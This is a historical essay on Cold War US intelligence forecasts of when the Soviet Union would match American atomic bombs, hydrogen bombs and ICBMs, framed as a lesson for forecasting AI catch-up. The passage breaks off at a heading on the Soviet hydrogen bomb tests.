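# Intelligence Forecasts of When a Rival Would Match a Technology Leader, and Their Use for AI

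## What a catch-up forecast is and how it can go wrong

A catch-up forecast estimates when one country or company will reach a capability that another already has. Governments want such forecasts when they lead in a technology that matters for war or trade and need to know how long the lead will last. Some of the best-documented examples come from the United States in the early Cold War, when officials tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, then a hydrogen bomb, a satellite and a missile that could reach American cities. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence, where US laboratories lead and other developers are trying to match them.

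The historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes how decisions in 1945 about diplomacy, military deployments and demobilisation depended on how many years the United States would remain the only country with nuclear weapons.

The leader is the first party to have a technology, and a follower is a rival trying to obtain it. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it. The United States exploded its first nuclear device on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union did so on 29 August 1949, so the lag for a first atomic test was four years and about six weeks. A forecast is too slow if the follower arrives earlier than predicted, and too fast if the follower arrives later or never. A forecast made in 1948 that the Soviet Union would first test a bomb in mid-1953 would have been too slow by almost four years.

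### What "has the technology" means

A catch-up forecast is useful only if the forecaster says which event the date refers to. Suppose a leader test-fires a new kind of missile in year 0. A rival starts its own programme that year, and an analyst says that the rival will "have the missile in five years". The rival's engineers have a workable design by year 2, their pilot plant makes its first usable batch of fuel in year 4, and a prototype flies in year 6. By year 10 the rival's army has 100 missiles at launch sites, with crews who can fire them.

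| What "have the missile" means | When it happened | The five-year forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the design | Year 2 | 3 years too slow |
| The pilot plant works | Year 4 | 1 year too slow |
| A prototype flies | Year 6 | 1 year too fast |
| The army fields 100 missiles | Year 10 | 5 years too fast |

A critic can use the analyst's one prediction to show either that analysts underrate rivals or that they overrate them. The length of the lag also depends on which events are compared. If the leader fielded its own 100 missiles in year 3, the rival was six years behind at the first test and seven years behind at deployment. Counting from the leader's first test to the rival's deployment gives ten years, but this mixes two different events.

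Forecasters often left the event vague, as Gordin complains of the atomic predictions, and official wording also shifted. In October 1946 US analysts expected the Soviet Union to bring a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953, and to have a stockpile by 1956. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a July memo to President Harry Truman, forecast when the first bomb would be completed. By September the agency was forecasting the first explosion instead, but it kept the same years. That change probably did little harm, since a country that has finished its first bomb can test it fairly soon. A stockpile takes longer to build. In the July memo the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if it completed its first in 1953, and at most 50 if it completed its first in 1950.

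The analysts were much more explicit by the time of the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which estimated when the Soviet Union would have intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a warhead between the Soviet Union and the United States. They defined a "first operational capability" as ten prototype missiles in the hands of trained units at completed launching sites, and expected it between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They defined a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles. Counting from the first ten, they thought the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles in about a year and 500 in two or at most three years. They admitted that both thresholds were arbitrary, but a reader could check whether the Soviet Union had reached them.

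The definition also required the missile to fly about 5,500 nautical miles, work about half the time, and have an even chance of landing within five nautical miles of its target. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the US armed forces, dissented on this point. He thought the Soviet Union could field up to ten less reliable missiles in the second half of 1958 if it wanted to, but would not meet the full standard until about mid-1959. So changing the required reliability could move the date by up to a year, even if forecasters agreed about the missile itself.

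The same estimate helps explain why deployment comes so long after a first test. The analysts expected the Soviet Union to need 20 to 50 test flights before the missile was accurate and reliable enough, at a rate that might climb to three or four a month. Even at four a month, 50 flights take more than a year. Factories would then need 10 to 14 months to go from six or seven missiles a month to 40, and might have to make over 700 to deliver 500, because training and testing use up missiles. An underground launching site would take 18 to 24 months to build, and a lightly protected one on the surface 9 to 15. Crews who already knew shorter-range missiles could retrain in about two months, but would need another six months to a year to become proficient. Some of this work can overlap, but a government can also decide not to pay for it, so a successful test shows only that a force is within reach.

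Definitions can also change between estimates. A later *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's published records, from after November 1959, again defined an initial capability as about ten missiles, but these now had to be "series produced" rather than prototypes. Factory production normally comes after prototypes, so the new definition gave analysts a reason to forecast a later date even if they had learned nothing new about Soviet missiles.

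### The most probable date and the earliest possible date

Many US estimates gave both a most probable date, which was the analysts' best guess, and an earliest possible date, before which they thought success almost impossible. In a July 1948 memo, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest date by which it was "remotely possible".

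Analysts reached an earliest date by assuming that things would go well for the rival and then working out how long the remaining steps must take. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) quotes a June 1947 report that used this method. Its drafters believed that the Soviet Union had at best a very small reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. They assumed, as a worst case, that Soviet work would now go as fast as American work had gone. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test, so the report added 31 months to June 1947 and gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit". A limit of this kind can be too late if the rival is further along than the analysts believe, or can go faster than the leader did.

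The forecast also depended on the route analysts expected the rival to take. In a note on the July 1949 estimate, a State Department official explained that the Soviet Union could not have enough bomb fuel before mid-1951 if it relied only on heavy-water reactors, because it had too little heavy water. The analysts kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because they had signs of a finished chemical plant that looked suitable for extracting plutonium. The official added that military planners used these estimates and "place a premium on being safe", so they assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly.

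The Soviet test came about ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one. The argument that followed shows how people can disagree about the size of a forecast's error when they remember only one of its dates. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, describes a closed congressional hearing in October 1949. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told the committee that the agency had made an "error of a few months" and that he did not think it had been taken by surprise. Senator Brian McMahon, the chairman, then read out the 1949 estimate, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

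Hillenkoetter's defence is weaker than it sounds. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that later oversaw US estimates, wrote that people may say "remotely possible" when they mean a chance below, say, 5 percent. If the CIA's analysts meant roughly that, they gave a bomb by mid-1950 odds of perhaps one in twenty, and a bomb by August 1949 even less. The bomb came ten months before mid-1950, which makes the forecast a serious miss. Still, someone who heard only McMahon's date would wrongly think that the CIA had promised Truman a monopoly until 1953.

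The same mistake can also mislead planners before the event. A planner who remembers only 1950 spends money early on a threat that the analysts thought would probably come later, and one who remembers only 1953 may have nothing ready in 1951. Even the two dates together don't show how likely the bomb is to come before 1953. The most probable date is only the single likeliest one, so two analysts can agree on it while one sees a 40 percent chance of a bomb before 1953 and the other sees 10 percent. The 1948 memo gave no such probability, which is one reason such forecasts are hard to score numerically.

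People also understood words of probability differently. In March 1951 Kent and his colleagues agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department planner asked what odds they meant, Kent said about 65 percent. This startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent.

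### Who made the US estimates

Until late 1950 this was the job of the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the CIA's analytical arm. ORE mainly combined and weighed what the State Department and the armed services sent it. For the Soviet bomb, however, it had its own group of physicists and engineers, many of them from the wartime American bomb project. Yet Steury counts about 80 ORE estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to atomic energy. The atomic forecasts appeared in memoranda and status reports, and in one paragraph of a wider survey of Soviet weapons. By July 1949 a joint committee was drafting them, with members from the CIA, the State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. It is therefore a little unfair to blame ORE alone for the 1949 error.

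The CIA's *Assessing the Soviet Threat* (1997) records that a new director, Walter Bedell Smith, broke ORE into three smaller offices in late 1950. One of them, the Office of National Estimates, took over the forecasts. Its main product was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal judgement agreed among the intelligence agencies. The agencies sent in written contributions, the office wrote a draft, specialists from across the government argued over it, and the heads of the agencies reviewed the result in a meeting chaired by the CIA's director. The director decided the final text, but the others could record a dissent in a footnote, as the Joint Staff's intelligence chief did over the 1957 missile estimate. That estimate was a Special NIE (SNIE), a type that answered one urgent question, and it came about two months after the launch of the first Soviet satellite.

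### What the analysts could see

The analysts had little evidence. In the late 1940s the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union, according to Gordin. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens and dropping them back in by air, but the Soviet authorities immediately arrested almost all of them and shot them. Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy in public when the Second World War began. Steury lists the fragments of evidence the analysts did have: prewar surveys of uranium deposits, censored letters from German scientists in the Soviet Union to their families, and reports from an East German factory that was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which was useful for making uranium metal. Where they had no evidence, the analysts used the American project as a guide.

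An explosion was much harder to hide. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Within three weeks, as Burr relates, government scientists had traced the dust to a Soviet test and Truman had announced the test.

Missiles followed the same pattern. By late 1957 analysts had tracked at least 300 launches of shorter-range missiles from one Soviet test range since the middle of 1953. They had also found a new range, about 3,500 nautical miles long, and detected four launches from it, two of which had put satellites into orbit. Yet the CIA had no direct evidence of ICBM launch sites or of preparations to make the missiles in quantity, and did not know which factories were involved. Two years later the CIA's *NIE 11-5-59* (1959) still reported a "paucity of positive intelligence". It instead gave considerable weight to the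 Soviet military's presumed needs, Soviet skill in related fields, and American experience with missiles.

A leader may want to know about choices that its rival has not yet made. Kent distinguishes these from facts that the rival is hiding. Better spying might find a hidden uranium plant, but the size of a missile force three years ahead may depend on a decision that nobody in Moscow has made yet. The CIA acknowledged that it had no evidence of a Soviet plan for 500 missiles. It had picked the number, estimated that several ways of deploying such a force would cost between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, and concluded that the Soviet economy could bear the cost. Readers can easily mistake such an estimate of what a rival could do for a prediction of what it will do.

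People who have studied catch-up forecasts disagree about which way the forecasts err. Some think experts overestimate how long rivals will take to catch up. Others think analysts overestimate their rivals and predict weapons that arrive late or never. Still others think the direction of the error depends on the case, and that forecasts of when a rival will first test a weapon may need the opposite correction from forecasts of how large its force will later be.

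## The view that experts give rivals too long: the Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known evidence for the view that experts give rivals too long. American and British officials forecast its date at least half a dozen times between 1946 and 1949, and the bomb arrived before every date they gave. Their forecasts also got worse as they collected more evidence.

### The official forecasts

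In October 1946 the analysts at ORE expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and warned that any estimate reaching ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork". The following June they gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date. Steury records that in December 1947 they doubted that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb before 1953 and thought it "almost certain" that it could not do so before 1951, but declined to name a probable date. By July 1948 they had put the earliest date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. They repeated both dates in a report sent out on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

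Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which drew up agreed estimates for the government, forecast in July 1948 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by January 1951. That date was about 16 months too late. The forecast was still much closer than the American best guess, although the committee relied on the same supposed shortage of uranium.

The December 1947 forecast is hard to excuse because it ruled out both 1949 and 1950 in nearly the strongest words available, while the analysts' other forecasts allowed for a bomb in 1950. Steury concludes that the forecasts as a whole became more precise and less accurate. The 1946 range gave readers no reason to prefer 1953 to 1950, but by 1948 the analysts were telling the president that 1950 was only remotely possible.

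On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it, ORE produced a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Burr (2009) takes the paper as a sign of how little contact ORE's analysts had with the people doing scientific intelligence.

### What Groves and the physicists guessed

Many people outside ORE also made forecasts, and Gordin has collected the best known. The forecasters included General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. The physicists Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe, Frederick Seitz, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer had all worked on the project, Compton as director of its Chicago laboratory and Oppenheimer as director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Other forecasts came from William Laurence, a journalist who had reported from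 inside the project, and Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican senator.

| Who | When | Forecast | Date implied | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 5 years with a major effort, 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace | 1950, or 1952–55 | 1 year too slow, or 3 to 6 |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–65 | 1 to 16 years too slow |
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 | 2 years too slow |
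| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, probably 20 | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years too slow |
| Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 | Almost 2 years too fast |
| Bethe and Seitz | March 1946 | About 5 years | 1951 | 1½ years too slow |
| Oppenheimer | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | None | Too slow |
| Compton | May 1948 | At least 4 years, perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 or later | At least 2½ years too slow |
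| Laurence | November 1948 | About 4 years | 1952 | 3 years too slow |

At a security hearing in 1954 someone read Oppenheimer's forecast back to him, and he replied that it was "a bad guess".

Groves gave very different forecasts within three months because he attached different conditions to them. In September he said that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industry. He probably meant that the two could overlap, which would put the bomb in 1950. Doing one after the other would take eight years, and his range for a relaxed peacetime programme started at seven. In October he said that the answer depended on how "all-out" the effort was and how far the rival ignored security. By November he was assuming complete secrecy. Groves evidently didn't expect Stalin to make a major effort, but for anyone who did, his first forecast was one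 of the best in the table.

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer forecasts, and that the shorter forecasts came closer. Groves, who knew more than anyone, gave the longest. But the length of a forecast did not always follow the forecaster's access. Compton had far more access than Laurence, yet both named 1952 as a likely or at least possible year. Bethe and Seitz had also worked on the bomb. Groves himself moved from five years to twenty without any change in his access. With so few forecasters, I would put more weight on Gordin's account of why secret knowledge might mislead than on the pattern itself.

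Gordin's explanation starts from how little anyone knew about how hard it was to build a bomb. By 1945 there had been two serious attempts. The Americans had succeeded in about three and a half years, and the Germans had failed. Physicists tended to think that the secret of the bomb was the physics, which was not very hard, and many of them had met Soviet physicists before the war and respected them. Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, thought that the real secret was the industry, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers.

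Groves also knew that an Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust, had gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Very few people had been told this, so it gave most outsiders no reason to lengthen their forecasts. This control did slow the Soviet project, but it was much less of an advantage than it seemed. Hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, when it was useful mainly as a yellow pigment, and prospectors soon found more.

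Institutional interests may also have influenced the forecasts. According to Gordin, the Air Force, which would deliver American atomic bombs, favoured short forecasts, while the Navy favoured long ones, perhaps because it feared that the bomb would make ships obsolete. Each service could find evidence for the date it preferred.

### The uranium estimate and the Bitterfeld calcium

ORE's analysts relied on uranium in their forecasts because an atomic bomb requires it and they thought they could measure the Soviet supply. They could not see inside Soviet laboratories, but they had prewar geological surveys. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Western governments also restricted exports of useful equipment from April 1946, and in March 1948 the analysts judged that shortages of it were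 holding back Soviet atomic plants. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why they moved their forecast towards 1953.

The analysts were wrong about the ore. By 1946 Soviet miners were working deposits in the Ural Mountains that were poor by American standards but usable. They had no direct evidence of these mines, although they knew a former director of the Czechoslovak uranium mines was prospecting for the Soviets near Tashkent.

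The American analysts had a way to check their uranium figure. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany told the Americans that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt writes in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that by mid-January he and his fellow analysts had learned that the Soviet authorities wanted 30 tons a month, so pure that the plant would have to distil it. Steury gives 30 tons as the amount the plant was shipping, but Lowenhaupt worked on the case. American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. German industry had used more during the war, but had not needed anything so pure.

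The obvious use for the calcium was making uranium metal, which factories do by heating a uranium compound with calcium to remove the fluorine or oxygen. Two atoms of calcium free one atom of uranium, and a uranium atom is about six times as heavy as a calcium atom, so a ton of calcium could in theory yield almost three tons of uranium. The analysts used a more cautious figure of about two tons. Lowenhaupt estimates in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that 30 tons of calcium was enough to make 60 tons of uranium.

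In June 1947 the analysts believed that the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. A factory running at the full rate of sixty tons a month, or 720 tons a year, would have used all of it in less than four years. Either Soviet planners had ordered much more calcium than they could use, or they had more uranium than the analysts thought.

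The analysts wrote that the calcium seemed to point to two large reactors for making plutonium, the artificial metal that can fuel a bomb, but that the estimated ore reserves could not support such a project. They trusted the ore estimate and concluded that the programme was "not proceeding well".

In July 1947 three rail cars of calcium left Bitterfeld for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German specialists were making uranium metal. Later that year an American laboratory tested samples and found the calcium pure enough to make reactor fuel. By mid-1949 the Soviet Union had received 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make about 1,500 tons of uranium. The ore estimate allowed for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. The analysts again relied on the ore estimate and assumed one large reactor, although the calcium deliveries pointed to two.

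Lowenhaupt calls this "hubris". Steury suggests, more gently, that scientists used to hard data may have distrusted reports from spies. By late 1947, though, the calcium evidence included shipping papers and laboratory tests, while the ore estimate came from old surveys, so the geology was not obviously the harder data. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure" and blamed estimates of Soviet ore based entirely on geological reasoning.

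Still, a better uranium figure alone would not have given the right date. A shortage of ore mainly limits how many bombs a country can make, and even by the analysts' low figures, the Soviet Union had enough uranium for a first bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the American plutonium programme made several bombs from about 500 tonnes of natural uranium.

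The July 1948 memo supports this reading. The CIA told Truman that its earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. It raised its forecast of the Soviet stockpile but left the date of the first bomb at mid-1953. If lack of uranium had been the main reason for expecting a long wait, the CIA should have moved that date earlier. The ore estimate probably misled analysts indirectly, by giving them a reason to dismiss signs that the Soviet programme was large and moving quickly.

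### The American timetable

Steury also blames the analysts for using the American project as a template. He argues that the American timeline was not valid for the Soviet project because Soviet engineers had advantages the Americans had lacked. The dates suggest that the template worked better than he claims.

The analysts' June 1947 calculation added 31 months, the time the Americans had needed to get from their first reactor to their first test, to the start date of the first Soviet reactor. Lowenhaupt reports that this reactor started up on Christmas Day 1946. Thirty-one months from then is late July 1949, about five weeks before the actual test. The analysts had the right interval, but they dated the reactor's start to mid- to late 1947, which Lowenhaupt calls crucial to their earliest date. Thirty-one months from the end of November 1947 is mid-1950.

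One match could be luck, but it helps separate two errors. The late starting date explains most or all of the gap of about ten months between the test and mid-1950. The remaining three years, from mid-1950 to mid-1953, came from the analysts' belief that the Soviets would probably work much more slowly than the Americans. A programme that started its first reactor in late 1947 and tested a bomb in mid-1953 would have taken about five and a half years, roughly twice as long as the American one.

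The calcium file contained a clue to when the new Soviet reactor started. In November 1946 the Soviet authorities sent Bitterfeld purity rules based on theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later concluded that the change resulted from running the reactor. At the time, he and his colleagues attributed it to an experiment with a partial model, about a tenth of full size, which could not sustain a chain reaction.

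American experience did mislead the analysts about the type of reactor. A plutonium reactor at the time needed either very pure graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons. In July 1949 a State Department official wrote that the government had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme and "not even low grade rumors" of suitable Soviet graphite. He said this was the first estimate based on reliable intelligence and that the earlier ones had been educated guesses. The evidence about heavy water was correct, but the bomb's plutonium came from a graphite reactor. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the head of the Soviet project had told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

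The calcium could also have helped here, because graphite reactors need much purer uranium than heavy-water reactors, and the Soviet purity rules were strict enough for graphite. Lowenhaupt finds it odd that nobody inferred a graphite reactor from this. He supposes the analysts were thinking of the Americans, who had learned to make very pure uranium and then used it in both kinds of reactor.

### Spies, German help and knowing that it works

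Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project had sent home much information about the American bomb, which Burr estimates saved the Soviet program a year or two. Groves knew more about this spying than other forecasters did but, according to Gordin, seems not to have considered it. ORE's analysts believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from the spying, and the CIA held that view until at least July 1950. By then the British had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed on atomic bomb secrets and early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

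If Burr's figure is right, a Soviet project without spies would have tested its bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. The test would then not have come before the CIA's earliest date, and the British forecast would have been close. The CIA's most probable date would still have been about two to three years too late. Espionage therefore explains part of the error, but probably less than half.

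The Soviets also had help from Germany. American and British forces captured the leading German atomic scientists, but the Soviet Union recruited several good ones, including the team that had made Germany's uranium metal. Analysts knew about many of these recruits but thought the lack of good ore cancelled out the benefit. Soviet troops also found uranium in Germany. According to Ord, Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, said this uranium brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. It would be wrong to add this year to the one or two saved by spying, because a bomb needs both a design and plutonium, and finishing one early saves no time if the other isn't ready.

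Some of the most useful information was public. In August 1945 the US War Department published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that described both ways of making bomb fuel: separating the rare explosive form of uranium, or making plutonium in a reactor. Time magazine pointed this out in the week after Truman's announcement and argued that there had never been an "atomic secret".

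Most importantly, the Soviets knew that a bomb could work. The Americans had not known this when they began, and Ord's history shows how much the doubt held them back. A badly run committee oversaw their early project for years, and its head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. They spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. They also pursued plutonium and several ways of separating uranium at the same time, because they could not tell which would succeed. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. A follower could skip the years of doubt and put most of its effort into plutonium.

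Senator Edwin Johnson came close to this point at the October 1949 hearing when, as Burr relates, he doubted that the Soviets could have found the best method without outside help. Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet science was very capable. He was right, but Fuchs's arrest a few months later revealed that the Soviets had also had help from a spy.

### Stalin's priority and the earlier start

Gordin thinks that the physicists who guessed about five years were closer than Groves partly by accident. Groves had correctly identified what would slow the Soviet project most: scarce uranium, ruined heavy industry, and the competing needs of a poor population. But he considered what the Soviet economy could do under normal conditions, and missed Stalin's willingness to override those needs. Stalin could send prospectors across Central Asia, strip factories from Eastern Europe and deprive civilian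 industry of resources without having to worry about unrest.

The analysts had a hint of this pressure. They wrote in their July 1948 memo that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed in the summer of 1947 by the lack of progress. They could read this as a sign that the project was going badly, but it also meant that the most powerful man in the country was watching it and wanted it to go faster. After the test, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) opened by crediting the programme's success to its top priority.

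They also moved the start of the Soviet program back to about 1943. Earlier they had supposed that the Soviet Union had no coordinated plan in August 1945 and decided to pursue a bomb around January 1946. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports a later study by two researchers at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force. The researchers found that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as American work and had continued for most of the war. Much of their evidence came from Soviet scientific journals in the Library of Congress, where any analyst could have read them.

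The wartime project was small, however, with only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 by Ord's count. It gave the Soviets a head start on the physics, which matters if a forecaster assumes that they began from nothing in 1945. But it cannot have done much to build the mines, reactors and chemical plants that took most of the time.

### Did "five years" keep moving?

Gordin argues that almost all of these forecasts left the predicted event vague, which hid forecasters' disagreement about what would happen within the "five years" they seemed to agree on.

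In December 1945 Vandenberg wrote that Russia could "work out this atom science in perhaps two years", and whether he was right depends on what he meant. If he meant a bomb, his forecast was almost two years too early, and it is the only one in the table that erred in that direction. He may have been right if he meant the science, since the Soviets had a reactor running within 13 months. A few months later he wrote that the American "secret" would not last more than five years, which may also refer to knowledge rather than a weapon.

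Gordin also argues that people who said "five years" in 1945 would say it again in 1947 and 1949, until it meant five years from whenever they were speaking. The forecasts partly support him. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz forecast a Soviet bomb in 1951, and in July 1948 the CIA forecast one in mid-1953, so both put it about five years away.

But from July 1948 until the test, the official date stayed at mid-1953, so the predicted wait shrank from five years to less than four. In 1948, Compton and Laurence both predicted four years. Most of the people Gordin quotes made only one forecast each, so comparing their forecasts shows that the common guess moved, but doesn't show that individuals kept repeating the same number.

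A forecaster who learns that a project is in trouble should predict a later date, and the analysts thought the Soviet project was in trouble. Their mistake was to rely on weak evidence of delay. Gordin also suggests that the CIA's dates simply split the difference between five years from 1945 and five years from 1948. Lowenhaupt's account better explains the mid-1950 date, which follows from the supposed date of the first Soviet reactor.

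### York's reply and Hillenkoetter's denial

The physicist Herbert York argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that experts had not been badly wrong. At the end of the war, he wrote, most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build a bomb. It took four years and six weeks from the first American test. York thought the bomb surprised officials because many had forgotten or never heard the experts' estimate, and because they considered the Soviet Union technologically backward. In 1949, Time quoted Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, saying much the same: "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right."

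The forecasts in Gordin's collection are slightly worse than York remembered. Szilard predicted six years, which meant late 1951. Bethe and Seitz predicted five years from 1946, which meant early 1951, though Time magazine made their forecast look better by counting from Hiroshima. Even so, these physicists missed by about two years or less, while the CIA's best guess missed by almost four. Bethe and Seitz were also estimating what any determined country could do, including France, Argentina and Sweden, and they were right about the one country on their list that made an all-out effort at once.

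York's claim that officials were forgetful is harder to accept. By 1949 officials had a newer estimate from their own intelligence agencies, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and it was sensible to prefer it to the guesses a few physicists had made three or four years earlier. The newer estimate came from trained physicists and engineers with access to secret intelligence, but it was less accurate. York's reply clears some of the scientists but makes the official record look worse, because the government had paid for a great deal of work that moved it further from the right answer.

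Hillenkoetter's claim that there had been no surprise is harder to defend, because it left out the most probable date. The CIA's memo of 25 October 1949, about a week after the hearing, also left it out and compared the test only with mid-1950. Senator Eugene Millikin called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chester Holifield was more forgiving, and told his colleagues that nobody could order intelligence from Russia the way they ordered groceries.

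Hillenkoetter could have made a better argument by pointing to the preparations for detecting a Soviet test. The Air Force had started them about two years before anyone expected a test, encouraged partly by what Lowenhaupt and his colleagues had learned about the German scientists. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had pressed for a detection system because he feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor". Burr writes that an interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. The forecast failed, but enough officials had doubted it, or worried about the consequences if it was wrong, that detection aircraft were already flying when the Soviet bomb went off.

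## The Soviet hydrogen bomb and what counts as a match

There is no agreement on when the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb, whereas everyone who argued about the atomic forecasts agreed on when it got the atomic bomb. In August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, the Soviet Union tested a powerful device that used nuclear fusion. In November 1955 it tested a different and much better kind. The US forecast can be called another bad miss if the 1953 device counts as a hydrogen bomb, or sound if only the 1955 bomb does.

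### Boosted bombs and two-stage bombs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, also uses fusion, the joining of light atoms such as hydrogen. A fission explosion provides the extreme heat needed to start fusion.

Designers can put some fusion fuel in with the fission fuel, so that both explode in a single stage. The fusion adds energy, but mostly it makes more of the heavy atoms split, which weapon designers call boosting. A boosted bomb can be far more powerful than an ordinary atomic bomb. But if designers keep enlarging it, it soon becomes too big for an aircraft and uses too much scarce material.

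In a two-stage bomb, a fission bomb sets off a separate charge of fusion fuel. Designers can make that second charge as large as they like, so a fairly small fission bomb can set off an explosion of many megatons. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton that of a thousand.) The physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out this design in early 1951, and all modern hydrogen bombs are based on it.

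### What American officials expected

On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. He also asked for a review of US strategy in light of the Soviet Union's "possible thermonuclear bomb capability", but did not say when the Soviets might have it. The review became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb when their programmes formally began, within a month of each other, so the Soviet Union was not yet a follower. According to *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996), the Soviet government ordered work on 26 February 1950 on two designs, the single-stage Sloika ("layer cake") and the Tube. The Tube resembled Teller's original hydrogen bomb design, which Fuchs had described to the Soviets.

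In October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed building the hydrogen bomb, but York quotes their view that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. They were writing about the American programme, which succeeded in under three. The same figure applied to the Soviet programme would have implied a two-stage bomb by early 1955, about nine months before the real one.

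By the spring of 1952 informed Americans disagreed sharply about Soviet progress. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the acting defence secretary, Foster, wrote that the United States had to assume the Soviets might be "as far along as we are". He was asking for a larger American programme, which gave him a reason to assume the worst. If he meant the two-stage bomb, he was far too pessimistic. The Americans had worked out its design a year earlier, and the first known Soviet record of it dates from January 1954.

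Bethe took nearly the opposite view that May, in a secret history of the American project. Hirsch and Mathews obtained a partly declassified copy, which they discuss in *The H-Bomb* (1990). Bethe wrote that every important point of the 1946 design had turned out to be wrong, so Soviet scientists who followed Fuchs's information would have failed as the Americans had. He thought a series of accidents had led the Americans to the two-stage design, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Teller replied that the old and new designs were closer than Bethe claimed, and that Fuchs had worked on some of the ideas that later proved crucial.

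The Americans tested the first two-stage device, called Mike, in November 1952, so only after that could anyone make a catch-up forecast in the strict sense. The agencies made one in NIE-65, a wide survey of Soviet strength up to 1957 that the CIA (1953) published on 16 June. The analysts made four separate judgements about hydrogen bombs:

- They had "no evidence that thermonuclear weapons are being developed" by the Soviet Union, although they knew of basic research that might be related.
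- Research and even field tests of thermonuclear reactions, based on what Fuchs had disclosed, might take place by mid-1953.
- It was "very unlikely" that the Soviet Union could test a "full scale thermonuclear device" based on those disclosures before mid-1954.
- There was also a possibility of field tests by mid-1954 using "other and advanced approaches" that Soviet scientists had developed independently.

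They added that the Soviets might test advanced models sooner if they learned of American developments through spying or some other leak. Elsewhere in the survey, they wrote that the Soviets could probably already build weapons of 200 to 500 kilotons.

The main date therefore rested on information that Bethe had called worthless a year earlier. The drafters may never have seen his history, which he wrote for officials with the highest clearances. But their mention of advanced approaches suggests they knew there was a better design than the one Fuchs had passed on. With the atomic bomb, analysts had wrongly assumed that the Soviets gained nothing from spies, so it was natural to pay attention to Fuchs, but the hydrogen bomb design he gave the Soviets did not work.

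### Which test matched the Americans

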